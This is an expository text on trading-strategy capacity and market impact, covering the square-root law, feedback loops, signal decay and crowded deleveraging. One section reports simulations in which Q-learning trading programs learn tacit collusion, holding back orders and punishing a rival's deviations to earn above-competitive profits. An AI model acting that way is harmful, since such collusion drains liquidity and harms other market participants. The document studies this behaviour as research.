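The law puts a limit on the amount of money a strategy can use. Suppose a strategy finds trades that gain 10 basis points on average before impact. Traders call this gain the edge, and here $e = 0.001$. Let the volatility be 2 per cent and the constant 1, and write $q = Q/V$ for the order's share of daily volume. Kyle and Obizhaeva read the formula as the average cost of the order, as a fraction of its value, so the gain left on each dollar traded is

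$$g(q) = e - \sigma\sqrt{q}.$$

The remaining edge reaches zero when $\sqrt{q} = e/\sigma = 0.05$, so $q_0 = 0.0025$, or 0.25 per cent of daily volume.

The most profitable size is smaller. Total profit is proportional to $q\,g(q) = eq - \sigma q^{3/2}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$e = \tfrac{3}{2}\sigma\sqrt{q}, \qquad q^* = \left(\frac{2e}{3\sigma}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{9}\,q_0 \approx 0.0011.$$

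When a strategy trades about 0.11 per cent of a share's daily volume, market impact takes two-thirds of its edge. For a share with a daily volume of one billion dollars, that is about 1.1 million dollars of trading.

| Order (dollars) | Share of daily volume | Impact cost (basis points) | Edge left (basis points) | Expected profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.6 | 9.4 | 9 |
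| 100,000 | 0.01% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 276 |
| 1,110,000 | 0.11% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 370 |
| 2,500,000 | 0.25% | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 20.0 | −10.0 | −10,000 |

A researcher who tests the strategy with orders of 100,000 dollars and assumes a cost of 2 basis points will estimate its profit correctly at that size. If the researcher then raises the order to 10 million dollars and still assumes 2 basis points, the expected profit is 8,000 dollars. Under the square-root law, the cost rises to 20 basis points and the order is expected to lose 10,000 dollars.

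Trading small amounts of real money first doesn't reveal a strategy's market impact, because small orders move the price too little to measure easily. If each order takes half an hour, the share typically moves about 55 basis points in that time for other reasons. To detect an impact of 2 basis points at two standard errors, a fund would need about 3,100 orders. An order for 1 per cent of daily volume should move the price by 20 basis points, so about 31 such orders would be enough, but each would lose money.

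The maximum profit is $\frac{4}{27}V e^3/\sigma^2$, which is proportional to the cube of the edge $e$. If overfitting made a true edge of 5 basis points look like 10, the best possible profit is an eighth of what the fund expected. If the fund still sizes its orders for a 10-point edge, market impact costs it 6.7 basis points, which is more than the 5 it earns.

These limits depend on how one reads the formula. If it gives the final price move and the average cost is two-thirds of that, the edge disappears at 0.56 per cent of daily volume and profit peaks at 0.25 per cent. If the same 10 basis points also have to cover the impact of selling the shares again, the limits in the table fall to a quarter of their values. In each case, the strategy keeps a third of its edge at the peak, because that fraction depends only on cost growing with the square root of order size.

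The formula also has a limited range, and *Co-impact* (2018) found that it works fairly well for orders between about 0.1 and 10 per cent of daily volume. For smaller orders, $A\sqrt{q+B}$ was a better fit, since measured impact doesn't fall to zero as the order shrinks. A likely reason is that other orders, some from the same final investor, are often trading in the same direction. The most profitable size in the example lies at the bottom of the reliable range, so the true cost there may be higher than 6.7 basis points. Above 10 per cent, measured impact levels off or even falls, but huge orders may not be cheap. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that traders often abandon an order that is becoming expensive and finish one that is going well, so the completed orders in a data set look cheaper than orders really are.

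### Measurements in Tokyo and on Apple shares

Measuring the square-root law requires knowing which child orders belong together, but public data don't show who sent each order. Sato and Kanazawa used Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify trading accounts. They followed every account in every heavily traded share over eight years, joined each account's orders into metaorders, and fitted $I \propto Q^\delta$ separately for each share, where $\delta = 1/2$ is the square-root law. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) cites their average exponent as 0.489 and their average constant as 0.842.

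They were partly testing the view that the exponent has no universal value. Several theories derive $\delta$ from features that differ between markets, so the exponent should differ too. In some theories it depends on how common very large metaorders are, and in others on how long runs of buying or selling last. Some measurements are consistent with this view. Kyle and Obizhaeva list two studies, one of them their own, that found exponents nearer to 0.60.

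According to Bouchaud's summary of the Tokyo results, the frequency of large orders and the persistence of buying and selling varied significantly from share to share, while the exponent stayed near one half. This is strong evidence against theories that tie the exponent to the other two. The exponent may still differ between shares, since estimates for single shares ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* attributes this spread to real differences in trading rules and investors, while Sato and Kanazawa attribute it to statistical error. Evidence from other markets favours a common value near one half. For example, *The square-root impact law also holds for option markets* (2016) found a similar curve in Capital Fund Management's options trades.

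The dispute over the exponent has only a modest effect on the capacity calculation. If the exponent is 0.6 and the constant is adjusted so that both curves give an impact of 20 basis points at 1 per cent of daily volume, the edge in the example disappears at 0.32 per cent of volume instead of 0.25.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tests the law on Apple shares, using every event in Nasdaq's public order book for the stock over 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025. The feed doesn't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess at the metaorders. He divided each day into 30-second intervals, marked each as mainly buying or mainly selling, and treated a run of intervals with the same sign as one metaorder if it lasted at least a minute and was clearly one-sided. This produced 1,012 metaorders in the first 20 days.

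With the exponent fixed at one half, the constant was 0.69. When Vasaikar estimated the exponent from the data, the result was 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.32 to 0.66. That rules out the linear model but not an exponent of 0.6. The fit also used averages for only four groups of order sizes. The constant was fairly stable, ranging from 0.63 to 1.01 when recalculated every week.

Guessing metaorders from public data can overstate impact, because a run of buying may combine orders from several funds whose total impact is then attributed to one trader. Vasaikar cites other work suggesting that this doubles the constant, and gives a corrected value of 0.34. With the uncorrected value of 0.69, the edge in the example disappears at about 0.5 per cent of daily volume. With 0.34, it disappears at about 2 per cent, because the limit varies with the inverse square of the constant. News can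 also cause both the buying and the price rise. Vasaikar's shuffling tests show that price moves go with the direction of trading, but they can't separate the effect of the trading from that of the news.

### Where the square root comes from

A fund can rely on the law for order sizes and market conditions it hasn't tried only if the mechanism behind it stays the same. The most common explanation starts from the orders that people would send if the price moved, most of which they haven't yet placed. Bouchaud calls this latent liquidity. Few people are willing to sell just above the current price, since those who wanted to have already done so, and the number grows steadily with distance. If the quantity on offer at a distance $x$ from the price is $\Gamma x$, then a buyer of $Q$ shares must push the price up until

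$$\int_0^{\delta p}\Gamma x\,dx = \tfrac{1}{2}\Gamma(\delta p)^2 = Q, \qquad \delta p = \sqrt{2Q/\Gamma}.$$

An order four times as large has to reach only twice as far.

The theory originally assumed that slow investors, who hold shares for a long time, account for a tiny part of trading. *The "double" square-root law*, which used the same Tokyo records as Sato and Kanazawa, found that these investors send about half of all market orders by volume. It also found that the impact of a single child order follows a square root, at a much smaller scale than the theory was meant to cover. Under the proposed fix, market makers first pass the shares among themselves, and the price moves until one of them finds a seller who wants to exit for good.

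The impact of the whole metaorder follows from the impact of its pieces. A child order of $q$ shares moves the price by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{q}$, and the effect then fades with the square root of the time since. After $N$ evenly spaced child orders, the sum is roughly

$$\sqrt{q}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)\approx 2\sqrt{qN} = 2\sqrt{Q}.$$

In the data, this pattern held for about the first 50 child orders, after which the price rose more slowly.

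The researchers used the same records to test whether it matters who is trading. They randomly reassigned the trader identities among the actual orders, so that each trader kept roughly the same number of orders but received other people's. They then built artificial metaorders from the shuffled identities and got the same square-root curve as before. This is hard to explain if impact depends on other market participants recognising an informed trader or noticing that a new metaorder has begun. The test is imperfect because the artificial metaorders are made of real trades from real buying and selling programmes, and they were generally smaller than the originals.

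J. F. Bonart has a rival explanation for the square-root law, which starts from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. If they are unpredictable both with and without a given trader, then the difference the trader makes must also build up like a random walk. The typical size of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the law follows without any reference to the order book. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this describes the spread of possible impacts, not their average. After 100 steps, a random walk has typically moved some distance from its start, but its average position is still zero. For the average impact to follow the law too, other traders would need to know when a metaorder began, and orders are anonymous. On one reading, Bonart's argument also implies that a single metaorder, placed long after the fund's previous one, shouldn't follow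 the law. Data from Bouchaud and colleagues' own firm seem to contradict this, though they say the question needs another look.

*Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) infers from Bonart's approach that if the market adapts to how a particular trader trades, the impact law depends on that trader's own pattern of orders and becomes a "moving target". This would affect any backtest with an impact charge, because a charge estimated from last year's orders may be wrong for a new strategy that trades faster or in longer runs. An optimiser seeking the cheapest way to trade under a fixed formula may find one that is cheap only because nobody has traded that way yet.

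### Inverse-volatility notes on 5 February 2018

A product's rules can force it to trade at the worst moment, and the price move this causes can force it to trade again. The VIX index uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the American share market to fluctuate, and traders can bet on it through futures contracts. Inverse-volatility notes paid holders the opposite of each day's percentage change in the price of these futures. They did well for years while markets were calm.

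To keep its promise, such a product must adjust its position every day. Suppose it is worth $A$ dollars and has sold futures worth $A$. If futures prices rise by a fraction $x$, the product loses $xA$ and is worth $A(1-x)$, while the futures it has sold are now worth $A(1+x)$. For the next day, the two must match again, so it has to buy back the difference:

$$A(1+x) - A(1-x) = 2xA.$$

It buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. Products that promised twice the futures' daily gain also had to buy $2xA$ after a rise, so the two kinds of product added to each other's purchases.

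If each dollar of buying raises the futures price by a fraction $\lambda$, and other news has caused a rise of $x_0$, the total rise satisfies

$$x = x_0 + 2\lambda A x, \qquad x = \frac{x_0}{1-2\lambda A}.$$

Suppose that buying one billion dollars' worth of futures raises their price by 20 per cent, and that news alone would raise it by 10 per cent. The final rise is 10.9 per cent if the products hold 200 million dollars, and 50 per cent if they hold two billion, in which case an inverse note loses half its value in a day. If $\lambda$ is the price rise per dollar of futures bought and $A$ is the money in the products, $2\lambda A$ corresponds to the product of the two slopes in Kwong's version of Soros's loop, and the price has no equilibrium once $2\lambda A$ reaches 1. Assuming that the price rises in proportion to purchases is a simplification, but it shows why the amount of money in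 the products matters. A backtest of the same rule on prices from before the products existed would show a 10 per cent rise however much money they held.

On 5 February 2018, American shares fell by about 4 per cent and the VIX more than doubled, from about 17 to 37. Credit Suisse's XIV, the best-known note designed to gain when VIX futures fell, lost about 96 per cent of its value, and the bank announced the next day that it would close it. *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* (Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen, 2021) attributes the collapse to feedback between the products' hedging and the price of the futures. The fall in shares would have hurt the notes anyway, and nobody can know how far the futures would have risen without the forced purchases. But the notes followed a fixed, public rule that required them to buy futures when prices rose, so other traders could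 buy first and sell to them at a higher price.

### Funds that push up their own returns

The price impact of a fund's purchases costs it money, but it can also make the fund's track record look better. When investors put new money into an exchange-traded fund, the fund generally buys more of the shares it already holds. These purchases raise the price of those shares, and the fund reports the rise as a return. Van der Beck and colleagues call this a self-inflated return.

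Their formula applies the square-root law to each holding. Suppose new money equal to a fraction $f$ of the fund's assets $A$ arrives in a day, and share $n$ makes up a fraction $w_n$ of the portfolio. The fund buys $w_n f A$ dollars of that share. Adding up the impact on everything it holds gives

$$R = \theta\sum_n w_n\,\sigma_n\sqrt{\frac{w_n f A}{V_n}} = \theta\sqrt{f}\;\sum_n w_n\,\sigma_n\sqrt{\frac{w_n A}{V_n}},$$

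where $\theta$ is the constant that the square-root law calls $Y$. The last sum, which the paper calls fund illiquidity, measures how large the fund's positions are compared with the normal trading in those shares. It is small for a fund that tracks a broad index and large for a big fund with a few favourite shares.

One unnamed fund in the study invested in a single theme. Its positions were about 20 times the daily trading volume of the shares it held, so an inflow of 1 per cent meant buying 20 per cent of a day's volume. With a volatility of 2 per cent and the paper's estimate of 0.78 for $\theta$, such an inflow adds about 0.7 per cent to the fund's return that day. The fund's price quadrupled in 2021 and collapsed soon afterwards, and its estimated cumulative impact followed a very similar path.

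Van der Beck and colleagues then looked at daily data on 1,868 American exchange-traded funds from 2019 to 2024. Flows and returns can move together even if flows don't move prices, because good news about an industry draws money into funds that invest in it. To separate the effect of flows from the effect of news, they compared shares held by the same fund on the same day. Shares in which the fund's position was larger relative to their trading volume rose more, which should not happen if the new money only reflected news about the theme. This comparison gave a $\theta$ of about 0.33. The figure of 0.78 comes from comparing whole funds, where it is harder to remove the effect of news, so the true inflation may be smaller.

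Investors didn't seem to distinguish past returns caused by a fund's own price impact from other past returns. New money responded to both almost equally, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.22. Money that came in because of earlier impact made up about 2 per cent of all daily flows, and between 8 and 12 per cent in the least liquid tenth of funds. The price impact of this money shifted about 500 million dollars a day between investors, mostly from late investors to early ones, according to an estimate that uses the higher value of $\theta$.

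Live results are therefore not necessarily more reliable than a backtest. The profit lost to the strategy's own orders, $F - O$, can be negative while a fund is growing, because each purchase raises the value of what the fund already holds. The gap turns positive when the fund stops growing and the temporary impact fades, or when investors leave and the fund has to sell. A manager can check for the effect by applying the formula above to the fund's daily inflows and the trading volume of its holdings, then subtracting the result from the reported return.

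It is hard to predict how long the flattering period will last. Funds whose prices had risen sharply and that had attracted the most impact-driven money crashed on average, but generally not within the first year. *Self-Inflated Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2025), a later version of the study, found that inflated funds underperform in the long run and that heavy ownership of a share by such funds predicts poor long-term returns for it.

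## How profits change when rival traders learn and adapt

A fund's profits can disappear even if its orders are small enough to leave the price almost unchanged, because other traders can find the same signal. Suppose that after a certain kind of Monday announcement, a 100-dollar share has risen by an average of 60 cents between Monday's close and Friday's. A fund that buys at Monday's close and sells at Friday's earns an average of 60 cents a share, minus whatever its own buying adds to the price it pays. When more funds buy on Monday, more of the rise happens on Monday and less is left for the rest of the week.

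The linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Let $G$ be the expected rise, $\lambda$ the price increase per share bought, and $Q$ the total that all the funds buy on Monday. Assume that Friday's price is the same whoever trades, and ignore the cost of selling. A fund that buys $q$ shares then earns $q(G-\lambda Q)$. If there are $K$ funds and each chooses its best order given what the others buy,

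$$q = \frac{G}{(K+1)\lambda}, \qquad G-\lambda Q = \frac{G}{K+1}.$$

If every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent, the results are:

| Funds using the signal | Shares each fund buys | Rise on Monday (cents) | Rise left to earn (cents) | Profit per fund (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 | 30 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 40 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 5,000 | 55 | 5 | 250 |

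Under the square-root law, the rise left to earn shrinks faster, to $G/(2K+1)$. That is a third of the original rise with one fund, a fifth with two and an eleventh with five.

Funds that expect rivals to buy at Monday's close have a reason to buy earlier in the afternoon. If five funds do so, 50 cents of the pattern's 60-cent gain come before the close, and a test on new data that buys at the close finds a gain of only 10 cents. If the pattern was worth 60 cents for nine years and 10 cents in the tenth, the ten-year average is 55 cents, so a researcher who looks only at the average would hardly notice that most of the gain has disappeared.

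### Published predictors: chance or copying

When an academic journal publishes a signal, many traders can learn of it from a known date, so researchers can measure how its profits change afterward. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. A predictor is a characteristic of a company, such as its size or recent return, that helps forecast which shares will do better. For most predictors, they sorted shares into fifths, bought the fifth that should do best according to the original study, and bet against the fifth that should do worst.

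The average portfolio earned 0.582 per cent a month over the periods that the original studies covered. Between the end of those periods and publication, a gap that averaged 56 months, the return was 0.150 percentage points (26 per cent) lower. After publication, it was 0.337 points (58 per cent) below the original level.

McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the end of a study's sample and its publication to separate chance from copying. Returns that were pure luck should vanish as soon as the sample ends, while real returns that readers trade away should hold up until publication and then fall. The 26 per cent drop before publication therefore estimates the effect of luck, and the further 32-point drop afterwards estimates the effect of copying. McLean and Pontiff treat the estimate for luck as an upper limit and the one for copying as a lower limit, since some traders probably read the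 studies before publication.

Other changes after publication also suggest that traders copied the predictors. Trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, concentrated more on the shares with poor predicted returns. Returns fell less for predictors that relied on shares costly or risky to trade. The returns of newly published predictors also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same traders were now using the published predictors.

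Copying that starts with a journal article counts toward $B - F$, defined earlier, because it would happen even if the fund never traded. Copying counts toward $O - L$ only if rivals learned of the signal from the fund's own orders.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more weight on luck. They rebuilt 72 predictors, dropped those with an original Sharpe ratio below 0.3, and found that the ratio fell by 43 per cent on average after publication. They then tested eleven possible explanations for why some predictors lost more than others. Four concerned how easily other traders could exploit the predictor, six concerned overfitting, and one was the publication date.

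The publication date alone accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in the loss, which was about five percentage points greater for each later year of publication. The overfitting measures accounted for another 15 per cent. Predictors lost more if they took more operations to calculate, or if their original results changed a lot when the researchers removed a few shares or the most influential 0.1 per cent of observations. The measures of how easily others could trade accounted for almost no further variation.

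These results conflict with McLean and Pontiff's less than they seem to. If copying cut every predictor's return by a third, it would explain much of the average fall but none of the differences between predictors, which Falck and colleagues studied. The publication date is also ambiguous, as they acknowledge, because researchers may have searched harder for patterns in recent years and funds may have become quicker to copy them. Falck and colleagues consider overfitting the greater worry for a fund that keeps its signals secret, because private ideas leak out slowly.

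Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen are more optimistic and find that most published predictors hold up. According to Falck and colleagues, the method behind this finding shrinks the original results towards zero, which reduces the later decline. A predictor can hold up in this sense and still be of little use to a fund. In McLean and Pontiff's study, the average portfolio still earned about 0.245 per cent a month after publication, enough to reject the idea that the returns had disappeared. But a fund with trading costs of 0.25 per cent a month would have gone from a clear profit to none.

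### Trading ahead of a split order

Rivals may be able to take some of a fund's profit without knowing its signal, by inferring its next orders from those it has already sent. The fund in the earlier example buys 500,000 shares in 1,000 child orders. If it spaces them evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, one order arrives about every 23 seconds. A trading firm that looks for regular patterns may notice this after the first 100 orders and guess that many more are coming.

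Suppose the price starts at 20 dollars and rises by one cent for every 50,000 shares anyone buys. By the time the firm notices the fund's buying, the price is 20.01. The firm buys 25,000 shares, which raises the price by half a cent, and waits while the fund buys 400,000 more. It then sells its shares, many of them to the fund, at about eight cents more than it paid, for a gain of 2,000 dollars. The firm's purchase made the fund pay half a cent extra on each of those 400,000 shares, which also comes to 2,000 dollars.

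If the regular buying stops just after the firm has bought, the firm sells again and loses little more than the bid-ask spread. A one-cent spread costs it 250 dollars. Including the spread on successful attempts, the firm breaks even if one guess in eight is right.

A fund can make its orders harder to recognise by varying their size and timing. It can also trade faster, though rivals may notice heavier buying sooner. Neither precaution helps in a backtest, where nobody reacts to the fund's orders. A live trial with little money may not reveal the problem either. In this example, buying 5,000 shares would move the price by a tenth of a cent, too little to interest the rival firm.

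The amount funds lose this way is hard to estimate because public data are anonymous. The earlier Tokyo test with shuffled trader identities suggests that detection is not the main source of market impact. But that result concerns averages, and a fund with a rigid schedule may pay more.

### Two algorithms that learn to hold back

The firm in the example follows a method that people designed. Rivals may also be programs that learn from experience, in which case each program's results depend on what the others are learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* and found that the programs competed less than they could have.

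Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that pay. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,x)$ for every action $x$ in every situation $s$. After taking an action and receiving a profit $\pi$, it updates one entry in the table:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right].$$

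Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience (0.01 in the main experiments) and $\rho$ is the value of a dollar one round later (0.95). The programs usually choose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes pick one at random, which they do less often over time.

In each round, two programs trade a new asset that expires at the end of the round. Before choosing one of 15 order sizes, each program is given the asset's exact payoff and the previous round's price and payoff. The programs trade alongside a noise trader, who buys and sells at random, and a group of investors who buy more when the price is low and ignore news. A market maker sees only the total orders from the programs and the noise trader, and sets the price. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate simulations, each until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

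The earlier example with two funds shows what the programs stood to gain. If each fund buys its competitive amount of 20,000 shares, each earns 4,000 dollars. If each buys only 15,000, together they buy what a single fund would, and each earns 4,500 dollars. But if one fund then raises its order to 22,500 shares, its best response, it earns about 5,060 dollars and the rival earns 3,375. Restraint therefore lasts only if buying more reduces a fund's later profits. If the rival responds by trading competitively in later rounds, the fund earns 500 dollars less in each of those rounds than it would have under restraint. If a dollar earned next round is worth 0.95 dollars now, one such round doesn't outweigh the initial gain, but two do.

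When there was little random trading, the programs found this arrangement by themselves. Their average profit was about 10 per cent above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the gain a perfect cartel would have made. Early on, when the programs traded mostly at random, large orders earned the most, so both adopted them and their profits fell. In occasional random trials, smaller orders then did better after rounds with only moderate price moves. Once both programs traded less, the price usually moved only moderately, so they kept trading less. After a large price move, large orders were still the best choice they had found, and those orders worked as a punishment.

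Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected order from the noise trader. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual trade had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made them trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and the effect was much weaker a round later. When the researchers stopped giving the programs the previous price, the extra profit fell to zero.

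Punishment failed when random trading was heavy, because a large price move no longer showed that the other program had stopped cooperating. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Large orders lose heavily when the noise trader happens to trade in the same direction, and after such a loss a program rarely tries them again. A lucky gain also distorts the program's estimate of an order's profit, but the program then repeats the order and corrects the error. Only the underestimates last, so both programs settle on small orders.

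In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices reflected the asset's value less closely. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word collusion, arguing that it means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves say the programs did not have. They define collusion by behaviour, as profits above the competitive level in a situation where a trader could gain at the others' expense by no longer holding back. The word matters legally because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. For someone testing an algorithm, the word matters less than the fact that the algorithm's profit depends on a rival's restraint.

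### Learning investors in a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of May 2026, compared Q-learning programs with a large language model in a game about withdrawing money from a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must choose between redeeming their share now for one dollar and staying until the fund's investments pay off. To raise one dollar in cash, the fund has to sell 1.25 dollars' worth of assets, and those who stay bear the loss. If $W$ investors redeem, each one who stays receives

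$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times 2\theta,$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how healthy the fund's investments are. With $\theta = 0.6$, staying pays 1.20 dollars if nobody redeems and about 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do. In theory, everyone should redeem when $\theta$ is below 0.5 and everyone should stay when it is above about 0.77. In between, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

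Both kinds of investor followed the theory at the extremes. In the middle range, the 30 Q-learning investors all redeemed when $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 with the same prompt, yet some redeemed and others stayed. The researchers used another language model to sort R1's written reasoning and found that some copies expected the other investors to stay, while some prepared for the worst case. Written reasoning may not show what produced a decision.

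The researchers then made the payoff risky while keeping its average the same. Before losses from redemptions, the fund paid two dollars per share with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors redeemed far more often, even when the fund was healthy and staying was clearly better. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience makes a learner permanently avoid an action.

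The update rule shows how this happens. With $\theta = 0.8$ and nobody redeeming, staying is worth 1.60 dollars on average. Because $\alpha$ is 0.1, the program cuts its estimate of that value by a tenth each time the fund pays nothing. Five failures in a row lower the estimate from 1.60 to 0.94, below the one dollar that redeeming always pays. The chance that any given five attempts all fail is about one in 3,000, but training ran for 500,000 rounds. After such a streak, the program redeems and rarely tries staying again. Its redemptions also lower the payoff for those who stay, so more of them learn to redeem. Slower learning delayed this drift toward redeeming, and smaller losses when the fund failed weakened it.

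In both simulations, the same bias led programs to avoid a risky action after bad luck. In Dou and colleagues' market, avoiding large orders raised both traders' profits, but in this one, avoiding a healthy fund left all the investors worse off.

The language models' behaviour also depended on details that a tester might overlook. When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health instead of the true figure, they all predicted that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their choices closely matched the theory. Fewer copies redeemed when the researchers removed every mention of funds and investing from the prompt but kept the payoffs.

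### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Neither simulation is evidence that trading programs collude or cause runs in real markets. Dou and colleagues' traders know exactly what the asset will pay. The main experiments have only two traders, and adding more reduced the extra profit. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle in a market whose basic conditions never changed. At one trade a second during American trading hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years.

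Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets, so firms could do part of that learning before live trading. Their results also held when they changed the learning settings and when the market maker was itself a Q-learning program. The fund in the ECB simulation has no market price, and its investors make a single choice between two actions. The simulation used one language model, so another model's choices might split differently or not at all. The learning biases seem more likely to carry over than any particular number, because they come from the update rule and not from the details of the market. They may be weaker in programs that learn in other ways.

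A test result depends on who else was trading, and the example of the 60-cent rise shows by how much. Take a program that has learned to buy 15,000 shares by trading against a copy of itself:

| Rivals trading at the same time | Rise left to earn (cents) | Profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 6,750 |
| One copy of the program | 30 | 4,500 |
| One fund buying 22,500 shares | 22.5 | 3,375 |
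| Five funds buying 10,000 shares each | −5 | −750 |

A backtest that ignored market impact would show a profit of 9,000 dollars in every row. Subtracting the cost of the program's own impact would lower that to 6,750 dollars, which is correct only if no one else uses the signal. Testing the program against a copy of itself gives 4,500 dollars, but a fund that relied on this figure would earn 25 per cent less than expected if its real rival had not learned to hold back. With five competing funds, the fund would lose money.

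Recorded prices have the same limitation, because they come only from the traders active at the time and the methods those traders used. A longer record covers more traders, but none who arrived after it ends. A fund that tests its program against simulated rivals can at least change their number, their learning method and, for language models, the model and the prompt. Tests that mix different kinds of rivals are still rare. Anand and colleagues tested Q-learning investors only with other Q-learning investors and R1 only with copies of itself, and they left markets that contain both to future research.

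## Crowded strategies and forced selling

A strategy is crowded when many traders hold similar positions and so tend to exit them together. Funds that trade the same signal end up holding the same shares. In the example of the 60-cent rise, that costs each fund part of its profit. It also means that when one fund sells quickly, the price of the others' holdings falls. Crowding does the most damage when the holders have borrowed, since a borrower who loses money may have to sell even if the signal still works.

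### The deleveraging loop

Suppose a fund has 1 million dollars of its own money, called its equity, and borrows 4 million to hold shares worth 5 million. Its leverage (the value of its positions divided by its equity) is 5, the most its lender allows. If the shares fall by 2 per cent, the fund loses 100,000 dollars. Its positions are now worth 4.9 million, but with 900,000 in equity and a leverage limit of 5, it can hold only 4.5 million. The fund has to sell shares worth 400,000 dollars. Selling positions to get back within a leverage limit is called deleveraging.

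For a fund with positions $V$, equity $E$ and leverage $L = V/E$, a fall of $x$ in the price forces a sale of

$$V(1-x) - L(E - xV) = (L-1)\,x\,V.$$

Since $V = LE$, the sale is also $L(L-1)xE$. The inverse ($L = -1$) and double ($L = 2$) volatility products therefore each had to trade $2xE$ on 5 February 2018.

Now suppose that 100 such funds hold the same shares, worth 500 million dollars in all, and that selling 40 million dollars' worth lowers the price by 1 per cent. After the first fall of 2 per cent, the funds together sell 40 million, the price falls by another 1 per cent, and they have to sell again. Each fall is half as large as the one before, so the loop factor $k$ is 0.5. If $A$ is the total that the funds hold, and selling $s$ dollars' worth lowers the price by $s/D$, where $D$ is the market depth, then an initial fall of $x_0$ becomes

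$$x_0(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{x_0}{1-k}, \qquad k = \frac{(L-1)A}{D}.$$

$D$ is 4 billion dollars, and the total fall is 4 per cent. The formula slightly overstates the fall because the funds hold fewer shares after each round of selling. In the table, only the leverage changes, while the 2 per cent shock, the 500 million dollars of shares and the market depth stay the same.

| Leverage | Loop factor | Total fall by the formula | Total fall as holdings shrink |
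|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 1 | no limit | 7.8% |

At a loop factor of 1, the second fall is as large as the first and the formula gives no finite total. The selling then stops only when the funds have much less left to sell or when buyers with their own money enter the market. In the last row, the funds end with less than half their original positions. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) follows the same rounds of sales and losses through a network of institutions until prices stop moving.

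*Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) proves that one holder's sales raise the leverage of others with overlapping positions, and adds that selling more doesn't always reduce the seller's own leverage. In the example above, the funds as a group can no longer reduce their leverage by selling once the loop factor reaches 1, because losses on the shares they keep raise it as fast as repaying debt lowers it.

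Most funds stay some way below their borrowing limit, so years can pass without any forced selling. *Fire sales forensics* (Cont and Wagalath, 2012) gives the example of a fund with 10 million dollars of equity, positions of 100 million and a maximum leverage of 12. A fall of up to 1.8 per cent forces no sales. A fall of 5 per cent halves the equity, and the fund has to sell 35 million dollars of its positions. Past the threshold, each further fall of 1 per cent forces the sale of another 11 million. A backtest on a period of small falls would therefore include no forced selling.

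Forced selling also weakens diversification. Cont and Wagalath simulated a million price histories for assets whose underlying returns were unrelated. When a fund that held all of them had to sell, the prices moved together. A strategy diversified across assets with low historical correlations can therefore lose on all of them at once if the same funds own them.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

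An investor can get caught in the same loop without borrowing. Portfolio insurance, a popular strategy of the 1980s, was meant to limit losses by selling shares as prices fell. In a simple version, an investor with 100 million dollars wants never to have less than 90 million. The difference of 10 million is the cushion. The investor keeps five times the cushion, or 50 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the portfolio is worth 95 million and the cushion is 5 million. The investor now has 45 million in shares but should hold only 25 million, and so sells 20 million. The deleveraging formula gives the same sale for a leverage of 5, with the cushion in place of equity.

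If the investor can sell after every small fall in prices, the holding shrinks along with the cushion and the portfolio never drops below 90 million. The rule fails if prices fall more than 20 per cent before the investor can trade. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent. An investor who began that day with 50 million dollars in shares and could not sell until the close would have ended with a portfolio worth 88.7 million.

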